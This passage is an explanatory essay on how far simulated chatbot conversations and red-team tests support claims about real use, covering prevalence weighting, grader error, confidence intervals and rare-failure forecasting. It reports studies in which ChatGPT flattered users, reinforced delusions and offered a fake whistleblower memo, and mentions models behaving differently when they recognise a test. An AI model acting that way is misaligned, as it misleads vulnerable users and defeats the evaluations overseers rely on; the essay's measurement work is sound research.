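# Generalising from a few simulated chatbot conversations to real use

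## What is being inferred when test conversations stand for real use

Chatbots such as ChatGPT talk with hundreds of millions of people, but hardly anyone outside the companies that run them can read those conversations. Researchers, journalists and developers who want to know how a chatbot treats its users therefore often stage their own. In these simulated conversations, a researcher plays the user, follows a script, or has a second language model, called a user simulator, write the user's messages. A person or another model then grades the chatbot's replies and counts how often a behaviour such as flattery or agreement with a delusion appears. The difficult step is drawing conclusions about real conversations from these results.

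In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) staged conversations about delusional and conspiratorial thinking, starting from fourteen opening messages. In five of these, the writer shows signs of mania or psychosis (one has slept two hours and reports that the lifts stop at whatever floor comes to mind). Another five pursue conspiracy theories, and four speculate more loosely. Kimi K2, an open-source language model, played the user for 20 turns, talking to ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5 through either the ordinary chat website or the API, the interface that programs use to send messages to a model. Running each opening once with each model on both the website and the API produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the replies for eight behaviours, including sycophancy (overt praise of the user), delusion reinforcement and referral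 to outside help.

In October 2025, the month of the API tests, OpenAI's chief executive said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Kirgis and colleagues used 56 conversations to try to learn, among other things, whether ChatGPT-5 behaves better than ChatGPT-4o and how common the bad behaviours are. Both answers come from the same 1,120 graded replies, but they are not equally well supported.

### Three kinds of claim

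The least demanding claim is that a behaviour can occur. One transcript is enough to support it, provided that somebody has read the reply and not just its score. In one of the 56 conversations, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vaccine vials, which shows that it could, regardless of who uses ChatGPT and for what. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise tests, restricts such existence claims to the condition under which someone observed the behaviour, and holds that the test alone does not justify inferring from them how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Finding no instance of a behaviour in 56 conversations would not show that it cannot occur.

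Showing that system A does something more than system B takes more than a difference in observed rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety rules. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%. These percentages accurately describe the attempts made. The claim that the first jailbreak is better also covers attempts that nobody made, so it treats the percentages as estimates of quantities in some wider population. The comparison is valid only if those two quantities are worth comparing and the observed rates are valid measurements of them. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition.

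A fair comparison of two chatbots uses the same scenarios, simulated user, number of turns and grader for both, and enough conversations to rule out luck. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same fourteen openings on every model and route, which meets much of this requirement. An advantage of comparison is that a grader who is equally harsh on both chatbots doesn't change which one ranks higher.

A prevalence claim states the share of real use in which the behaviour occurs. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template for it: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. A staged study tends to specify the concept and the instances but not the population. The paper gives the example of an evaluator who wants to know how prevalent stereotyping by a conversational search engine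 is under typical use. If the evaluator samples from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), they will probably vastly overestimate it. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own tests in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and the error rates do not represent its average traffic from real users.

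*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares this problem to an older one in medicine, the use of surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as a blood value, that stand in for the outcome a doctor cares about. A surrogate supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. Simulated conversations are surrogates for real use, so a prevalence claim based on them needs some evidence from outside the simulation linking them to real use.

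### The target population and the unit of counting

The target population is the set of real messages, conversations or users that a claim is about, in a stated product and period. "ChatGPT users" is too vague. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives a usable definition. Its population is ChatGPT traffic to the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

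Kirgis and colleagues ran their website conversations in temporary-chat mode and the rest through the API. Because of the exclusions, none of their 56 conversations would have belonged to this population, even if a real person had typed every word. Neither choice is a mistake, but a rate from one study is not a rate for the other's population, and a reader who sees "ChatGPT" in both may not notice the difference.

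How common a behaviour appears also depends on whether it is counted by user, conversation or reply. Suppose an invented chatbot has 1,000 users in a given week, who hold 10,000 conversations and receive 100,000 replies. Ten of the users each have two conversations in which the chatbot reinforces a delusion, three times in each.

| Unit | With the behaviour | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
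| Conversation | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| User per week | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

All three rates are correct, though the largest is almost seventeen times the smallest. The rate per user also depends on the period measured. When the same 1,000 people come back for four weeks, the monthly rate per user is 4% if a different ten users have the experience each week, but 1% if the same ten have it every week. If all 60 replies had gone to one person, the rate per reply would still be 0.06%, but the rate per user would fall to 0.1%.

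Figures from real use also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo, the technology news site, converted these into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. For suicidal thinking, OpenAI gave figures of 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. These two figures also use different definitions, since the one for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs.

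Some platforms count views instead. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, since one post may get many views or none.

The headline measure of Kirgis and colleagues is the total strength of a behaviour per turn, averaged across turns. Graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and could mark several instances in one reply. An average of 0.6 could therefore mean mild flattery in 60% of replies or strong flattery in 20%. The measure is adequate for comparisons, but to find prevalence someone would first have to go back to the grades and count the replies, or conversations, with and without the behaviour.

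### The prevalence formula

Real use is a mixture of many kinds of conversation, and a behaviour may be frequent in one kind and almost absent in another. The overall prevalence is the weighted sum

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{z} w(z)\, r(z)$$

Here *z* is a kind of conversation, and the kinds must cover the whole target population without overlapping. The weight *w*(*z*) is the share of the target population in kind *z*, so the weights add up to 1. The conditional rate *r*(*z*) is how often the behaviour occurs within that kind. The symbol Σ means adding up weight times rate over all kinds. The weight and the rate must use the same unit, so a rate per 20-turn conversation must be paired with a share of conversations, not messages.

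In an invented example, 95% of conversations are practical tasks, with a conditional rate of 0.01%; 4.9% are personal talk, with a rate of 0.5%; and 0.1% involve a user with delusional ideas, with a rate of 30%. Multiplying each share by its rate gives 0.0095%, 0.0245% and 0.03%, which add up to a prevalence of 0.064%. A researcher who stages only delusional scenarios would measure 30%, which is a correct estimate of *r* for that kind of conversation but more than 400 times the prevalence. The researcher would also miss the two ordinary kinds, which produce over half of all cases.

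*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the same idea by multiplying each risk category's failure rate on a benchmark by that category's share of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A 1% failure rate therefore counts for more in a common category than in a rare one. The paper presents the products as a rough picture of relative exposure, not as precise risk estimates. This caution seems right, since the kind *z* used for the weight seldom exactly matches the kind *z* used for the rate.

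Such a mismatch can arise with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reports that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is a weight, since it measures how often users write such messages. On its test of difficult mental-health conversations, the company scored its new model as compliant 92% of the time. The remaining 8% can't be multiplied by the 0.01% to estimate that eight in every million messages get a bad reply, because the 8% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, while the 0.01% includes easy ones too.

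The weight given to each kind of conversation can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose system A fails in 10% of crisis conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and system B fails in 5% and 0.5%. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds, A fails more often, at 5.05% against 2.75%. If crises make up 1% of real use, A fails in about 0.2% of conversations and B in about 0.55%. The order is the same for every mixture only if one system has the higher failure rate in every kind of conversation.

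### Five places where a simulated study can go wrong

The formula also makes it easier to say what kind of mistake a study has made.

1. Too few conversations. With a handful of conversations per kind, each estimate of *r* may be far off by chance alone. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

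2. Wrong weights. The mix of scenarios reflects what the researcher found interesting or had to hand. Sheer size does not help with this. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental-health conversations, comprises 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and they all grow out of 106 seed scenarios. More runs pin down *r* for those scenarios and leave *w* exactly as unknown as before.

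3. A user who does not act like a user. Kirgis and colleagues instructed Kimi K2 to trust the chatbot, to let itself be led into delusional thinking and never to end the conversation. Real people differ in how trusting they are, and all of them can close the window. The paper itself notes that nobody calibrated this simulated user against real conversations.

4. A system that is not the deployed one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and the context of use. In their example two clinics run the identical model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight through, while the other makes the model ask about medication and allergies first, and no test of the bare model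 could tell the two apart. Kirgis and colleagues indeed found that the website and the API gave different results. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test.

5. An unreliable grader. The study then measures how often the grader reports the behaviour, which may be far from how often it occurs.

### Grader error when the behaviour is rare

Graders of chatbot conversations can disagree a lot. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two research assistants' scores correlated at 0.68 for help referral but only 0.09 for harmful advice, which is close to no agreement. The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used, which makes those comparisons more credible but does little to show how common harmful advice is.

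When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate grader can greatly overestimate how often it occurs. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of replies, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the replies that show the behaviour) and a specificity of 99% (it passes 99% of the replies that don't). Among 100,000 replies, the grader correctly flags 90 of the 100 true cases but wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. The measured rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and about eleven in twelve flags are false. OpenAI makes the same point about its own traffic estimates, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

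In general, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model graders,

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

where *p* is the measured rate, θ the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With the numbers above, it returns the correct 0.1%. But the analyst has to know *c* very precisely. If the analyst puts the specificity at 99.2% when it is really 99%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.32%, about three times the true rate. At an assumed 98.9%, it comes out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable whenever the denominator is small, that is, when the grader barely separates true cases from non-cases.

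Dobi and colleagues conclude that when violations are rare, false positives cause most of the error in the estimate, because missed cases can shrink it only by a bounded fraction. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

A grader can also miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in deployed transaction agents. If such a judge reports a defect rate near zero, we can infer almost nothing about the true rate.

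False positives distort the result much less in a test made up of risky scenarios. If the true rate there is 30%, the grader with 99% specificity gives a rate of 27.7%, and over 97% of its flags are right. A researcher may therefore validate a grader on staged conversations, find it excellent, and then run it on ordinary traffic, where most of its flags are wrong. Reading the 1,089 flagged replies by hand removes the false positives and is far less work than reading all 100,000, but it doesn't recover the ten true cases the grader missed.

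## How much a small number of conversations can show

Suppose researchers run one conversation from each of the 14 openings that Kirgis and colleagues used and, unlike in the real study, find no failures. A chatbot that fails in 10% of conversations would still get through 14 without a failure about 23% of the time, so the result can't rule out a true failure rate of 10%.

A short calculation shows what it can rule out. If every conversation independently has probability θ of a failure, the chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The exact upper 95% limit is the value of θ that brings this chance down to 5%:

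$$\theta_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a study finds no failures in 14 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 19%. For 56 conversations, it is about 5.2%. If the true rate were higher than the limit, fewer than one in twenty studies of that size would find no failures. The limit is roughly 3/*n* for *n* conversations, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives 21% for 14 conversations and 5.4% for 56, and it gets closer to the exact limit as *n* grows.

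The same reasoning works for studies with some failures. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a failure rate only if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or the chance of seeing at most as many, would be below 2.5%. One failure in 14 conversations is an observed rate of 7%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 34%.

These limits hold only if the conversations are independent draws from the target population. Kirgis and colleagues chose their openings by hand, so finding no failures would not put a ceiling of 19% on the failure rate among real users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that, without some link between test and deployment, even a test with no failures places no upper bound on the deployed failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails only when users paste in their diaries, and no test scenario includes a diary. The test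 will find no failures however many conversations the researchers run, while the real failure rate will depend on how many people paste in diaries.

### Error bars in small studies

Most published error bars rest on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every evaluation score, together with the number of questions. For a pass-or-fail measure with observed rate *s*, the standard error is

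$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so this interval depends on the same sampling assumption as the exact limit.

The formula gives strange results in a small study. With 2 failures in 14 conversations, the interval runs from −4% to 33%. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that 14 conversations were enough to establish the failure rate exactly.

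Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how reliable confidence intervals are when an evaluation has few questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true success rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary.

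For 0 failures in 14, the upper ends of these intervals are 21.5% (Wilson), 21.8% (Bayesian) and 23.2% (Clopper–Pearson). They are higher than the 19% above because two-sided intervals allow a 2.5% error at each end, while the 19% limit allows the whole 5% at the top. The choice among the three matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation. Miller mostly discusses evaluations with several thousand questions, and his advice suits those. But Bowyer and colleagues point out that their alternatives perform no worse there, so researchers have little reason to guess whether a study is large enough for the simpler formula.

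### Why 280 turns may be worth only 42

Replies from the same conversation resemble each other. A chatbot that has agreed at turn 3 that the lifts are sending messages will probably still agree at turn 4. Conversations that start from the same scenario resemble each other too. A study with 14 conversations of 20 turns each has 280 graded replies, but they are not independent, so the upper limit of about 1% that the rule of three gives for 280 replies is too low.

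Survey statisticians describe this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two turns from one conversation are no more alike than two turns from different conversations, and 1 if all turns in a conversation always get the same grade. For clusters of *m* observations, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

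The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 280 turns carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Longer conversations would hardly help, because however long they ran, the 14 conversations would never carry more information than 14/0.3, or about 47, independent turns.

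The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated from test results that ρ was 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks taken from the same software repository. If turns in a conversation were as alike as the maths problems, 280 turns would be worth about 19 independent ones, compared with about 164 if they were as alike as the programming tasks.

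Qiu also shows that ignoring clustering can make confidence intervals far too narrow. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored the same model on each set. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Large tests have this problem as well. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the passages tripled the standard error.

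Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which uses the test results to estimate how much results in the same cluster resemble each other. A few clusters provide little data for that estimate. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow in small evaluations, and that only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from just two repositories, a method that resampled whole repositories produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 53% of the time. With a single repository, they never did. He recommends taking ρ from a pilot study or from earlier results on other systems. This is the only option when every reply gets the same grade, because such results contain no information about ρ.

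Putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives a limit of about 7% for the 42 turns. This is only a rough guide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters. It also warns that an expert who sends a chatbot a hundred attacks, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

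### Running the same scenarios again

A cheap way to enlarge a study is to run its scenarios several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second conversation from the same opening may go differently, and repeated runs show how often that opening leads to a failure. But they add no new openings. Miller separates the two sources of variance. For *n* scenarios with *K* runs each,

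$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance of the scenarios' own failure rates and *V*<sub>within</sub> is the average variance of a single run around its scenario's rate. More runs reduce only the part that comes from the model's randomness.

In Miller's worked example, the rates range evenly from 0 to 1, which makes *V*<sub>between</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>within</sub> 1/6. Running 14 scenarios once each gives a standard error of 13.4 percentage points. Running each scenario ten times, for a total of 140 conversations, reduces it to 8.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.7. Running 140 different scenarios once each gives a standard error of 4.2 points with the same number of conversations.

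Repeated runs are more useful for finding out whether a failure can occur at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording, but gave at least one to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts each. The researchers also had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the models being tested. This could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

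Repeated runs also make it easy to report a rate in the wrong unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a reference refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

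### Detecting a difference between two chatbots

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference δ that a test is likely to detect when both models answer the same *n* questions *K* times each:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' underlying rates, and σ² is each model's randomness on a given question. The term in front is about 2.8 at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Using the same questions for both models makes ω² smaller, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

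In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. With 198 questions answered once each, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points, and ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5. With 14 scenarios, the same formula gives about 50 points for one run each, or 28 for ten. These last two figures are rough because the formula relies on the normal approximation, and they assume that each conversation is graded pass or fail. The strength ratings that Kirgis and colleagues used contain more information, so their comparisons can probably detect smaller differences. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,000 questions, even without any randomness in the model's answers.

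Rare failures require even larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the power of eight public test suites to detect that a new model has halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, reaches 22.6%, so it would miss a real improvement of this size more than three times out of four. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough. The paper assumes these harm rates rather than measuring them. It also treats all prompts as independent, so clustering would make the real power lower.

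When failures are rare, a set of conversations can be large enough to show that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time but far too small to show that it improves on its predecessor. If 299 independent prompts produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Even a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 100,000 would happen 8,000 times a week if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week. The table shows how many independent conversations researchers need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and how likely 56 conversations are to include one.

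| True failure rate | Conversations needed | Chance of seeing one in 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 0.056% |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations. A study that large has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations, but it could easily miss anything much rarer.

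Finding no failures is also weak evidence when the behaviour is rare. Suppose we want to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who considered both rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

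### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information out of a test without failures. A single reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. But each query also has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. This may be one in a million for one query and one in a thousand for another, even if both happened to get a harmless reply. The method uses these probabilities to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set:

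1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many replies or by computing how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
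4. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, by setting *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows a distribution from one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of *S*(ψ) falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

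Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. This tenfold step shrinks the exponent from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. On a straight line, each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, to 4.17 for one query in 10,000 and 3.47 for one in 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1 in 3,000, far higher than for any query in the test.

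To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, which suggests that the misses were large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

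Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They sample from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then reweight the results to match the original. This requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT.

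The forecasts also depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. The fitted line describes the upper tail of the test queries' distribution, and another distribution may have a different tail. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, which held in their experiments because one model wrote both the test queries and the "deployment" queries. Their accuracy figures therefore do not include any error from an unrepresentative test. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw test queries from past usage or a small beta release, but warn that users may change what they ask as models improve and that attackers will adapt. With fourteen hand-picked openings, the ten highest scores would be most of the sample, and the line would describe the researchers' choice of openings instead of the rare extremes of real use.

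## How the choice of scenarios sets the measured rate

Every test has its own mix of conversations. If *q*(*z*) is the share of test scenarios of kind *z*, and *r*(*z*) is the conditional rate as before, the test measures

$$\text{measured rate} = \sum_{z} q(z)\, r(z)$$

The prevalence formula gives the measured rate when the researcher's mix *q* replaces the real mix *w*. The invented chatbot from the earlier example failed in 0.01% of practical conversations, 0.5% of personal ones and 30% of those with a delusional user. A researcher could get any failure rate between 0.01% and 30% from it by changing only the mix, even with perfect grading and unlimited conversations.

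### Where scenarios come from

Researchers who invent their scenarios can raise or lower the measured rate of dangerous behaviour. If they are looking for such behaviour, they will write dangerous requests far more often than users do, which raises the rate. But they also tend to state the danger openly, which can lower it, because a chatbot may refuse an open request that it would have granted if the same need had come up gradually over a long conversation.

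Other scenarios come from published cases. Some tests of delusion reinforcement, for example, adapt reports of users' delusions. Something like these scenarios really happened, but a conversation usually becomes a published case because it ended badly, and people rarely write up similar conversations that ended well. The measured rate will therefore tend to be too high for that kind of user in general. It can also be too low, because developers read the same reports and may have fixed those particular cases.

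Developers also keep scenarios because a model once failed on them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 scenarios, and its chatbot fails 1% of the time on 900 of them and 50% of the time on the other 100, for an average failure rate of 5.9%. The developer runs each scenario once and keeps the roughly 59 that produced a failure. The failure rate on these was 100% because only failures were kept. If the developer runs them again, the unchanged chatbot fails about 43% of the time, because some of the original failures were due to chance. Someone who forgot how the scenarios were chosen could mistake this drop for an improvement.

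Researchers can avoid choosing the mix of scenarios themselves by drawing conversations at random from usage logs, which gives the same mix as the recorded traffic. But a random draw contains very few risky conversations, so researchers usually filter the logs for the topic they care about. The wording still comes from real users, but the researchers have again chosen the mix.

### What an enriched sample is good for

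An enriched sample, in which difficult or risky conversations are deliberately more common than in real use, greatly reduces the number of conversations a researcher has to go through. In the invented example, one conversation in 1,000 involved a delusional user. Suppose a new version of the chatbot fails in 20% of such conversations instead of 30%. With about 300 independent conversations of this kind per version, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find that many in random traffic, the researcher would have to go through about 300,000 conversations per version.

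A developer who wants to find failures, or to learn whether a change reduced them, should test on a sample with a larger share of failure-prone conversations than real use contains. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are a test set of this sort. The failure rate on such a set is not the rate in real use, because it depends on how many failure-prone conversations the developer included. A developer who knows the share of each kind of conversation in both the test and real use can correct for this by weighting the results, provided that the test conversations of each kind resemble the real ones.

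Even a comparison between two chatbots can mislead if the developer used one of them to select the scenarios. Suppose a new chatbot fails 5.9% of the time across the original 1,000 scenarios, just as the old one does, but its failures are unrelated to the old one's. On the 59 scenarios that the old chatbot failed, the new one will fail about 6% of the time and the old one, when rerun, 43%, although neither is better overall. A fairer set would come from people who had not seen either chatbot's answers, or would include failures of both.

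### How far test prompts are from real ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures how much two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench, differ from ordinary messages. The ordinary messages are 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out different chatbots. The paper converts every prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. TF-IDF is based on the wording and gives more weight to terms that few prompts contain. MiniLM, a small neural network, gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

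Benchmark prompts have an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real messages is 0.057 and 0.055, so they are 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real messages.

That ratio is hard to interpret because the paper gives no figure for how similar the real messages are to each other. Two random messages may well have a similarity of around 0.05 too, since people ask chatbots about everything from code to recipes. In that case the ratio would mostly show that the benchmarks are narrow, as expected for collections of harmful requests. The paper also measures the distance between whole sets of prompts, and by that measure AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from the real messages. A researcher therefore can't treat agreement between the two benchmarks as a sign that a result they share holds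 for ordinary use.

The paper's own caveat, which matters more for safety, is that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, while real traffic also contains deliberate attacks. AdvBench prompts could be unlike ordinary messages but similar to what attackers write, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper's authors know of none. Text similarity also can't show how much the failure rates differ, since two prompts with almost the same words may get very different answers.

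Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, made a more informative comparison by sorting questions into categories. They compared 6,070 real questions about climate change from LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ClimateQ&A (a specialised chatbot for the French public) with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, user intent and the form of answer it called for. A question could have up to three labels of each kind, with the most relevant one counting most.

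The two groups differed a lot on all three:

- Topic: the share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark. Climate policy and the energy transition, which came up often in the real questions, were almost absent from it.
- Intent: about 60% of the benchmark consisted of looking up facts, roughly 40 points more than in real use. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.
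- Form: the benchmark mostly called for a short value, a brief statement or a choice among given options, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists. The largest gap was 37 points.

The gaps in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the narrow choice of topics does not explain them. A model could therefore score high on ClimaQA and still advise someone badly on a heat pump. Liu and colleagues showed that the mix of questions is wrong, but they did not compare models' answers, so they did not show how much correcting the mix would change a model's score.

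The three sources of real questions had very similar topic mixes, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Questions that people asked each other on Reddit were also similar, at 0.85 or more. A researcher without access to a company's logs may therefore be able to approximate the topic mix reasonably well from public sources. This works less well for intent, since people in the two general collections asked for writing help more often than people on Reddit or ClimateQ&A did. The study also covers only one benchmark, and its chatbot users were mostly English speakers who had agreed to share their conversations.

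### Political bias in a test set and in real traffic

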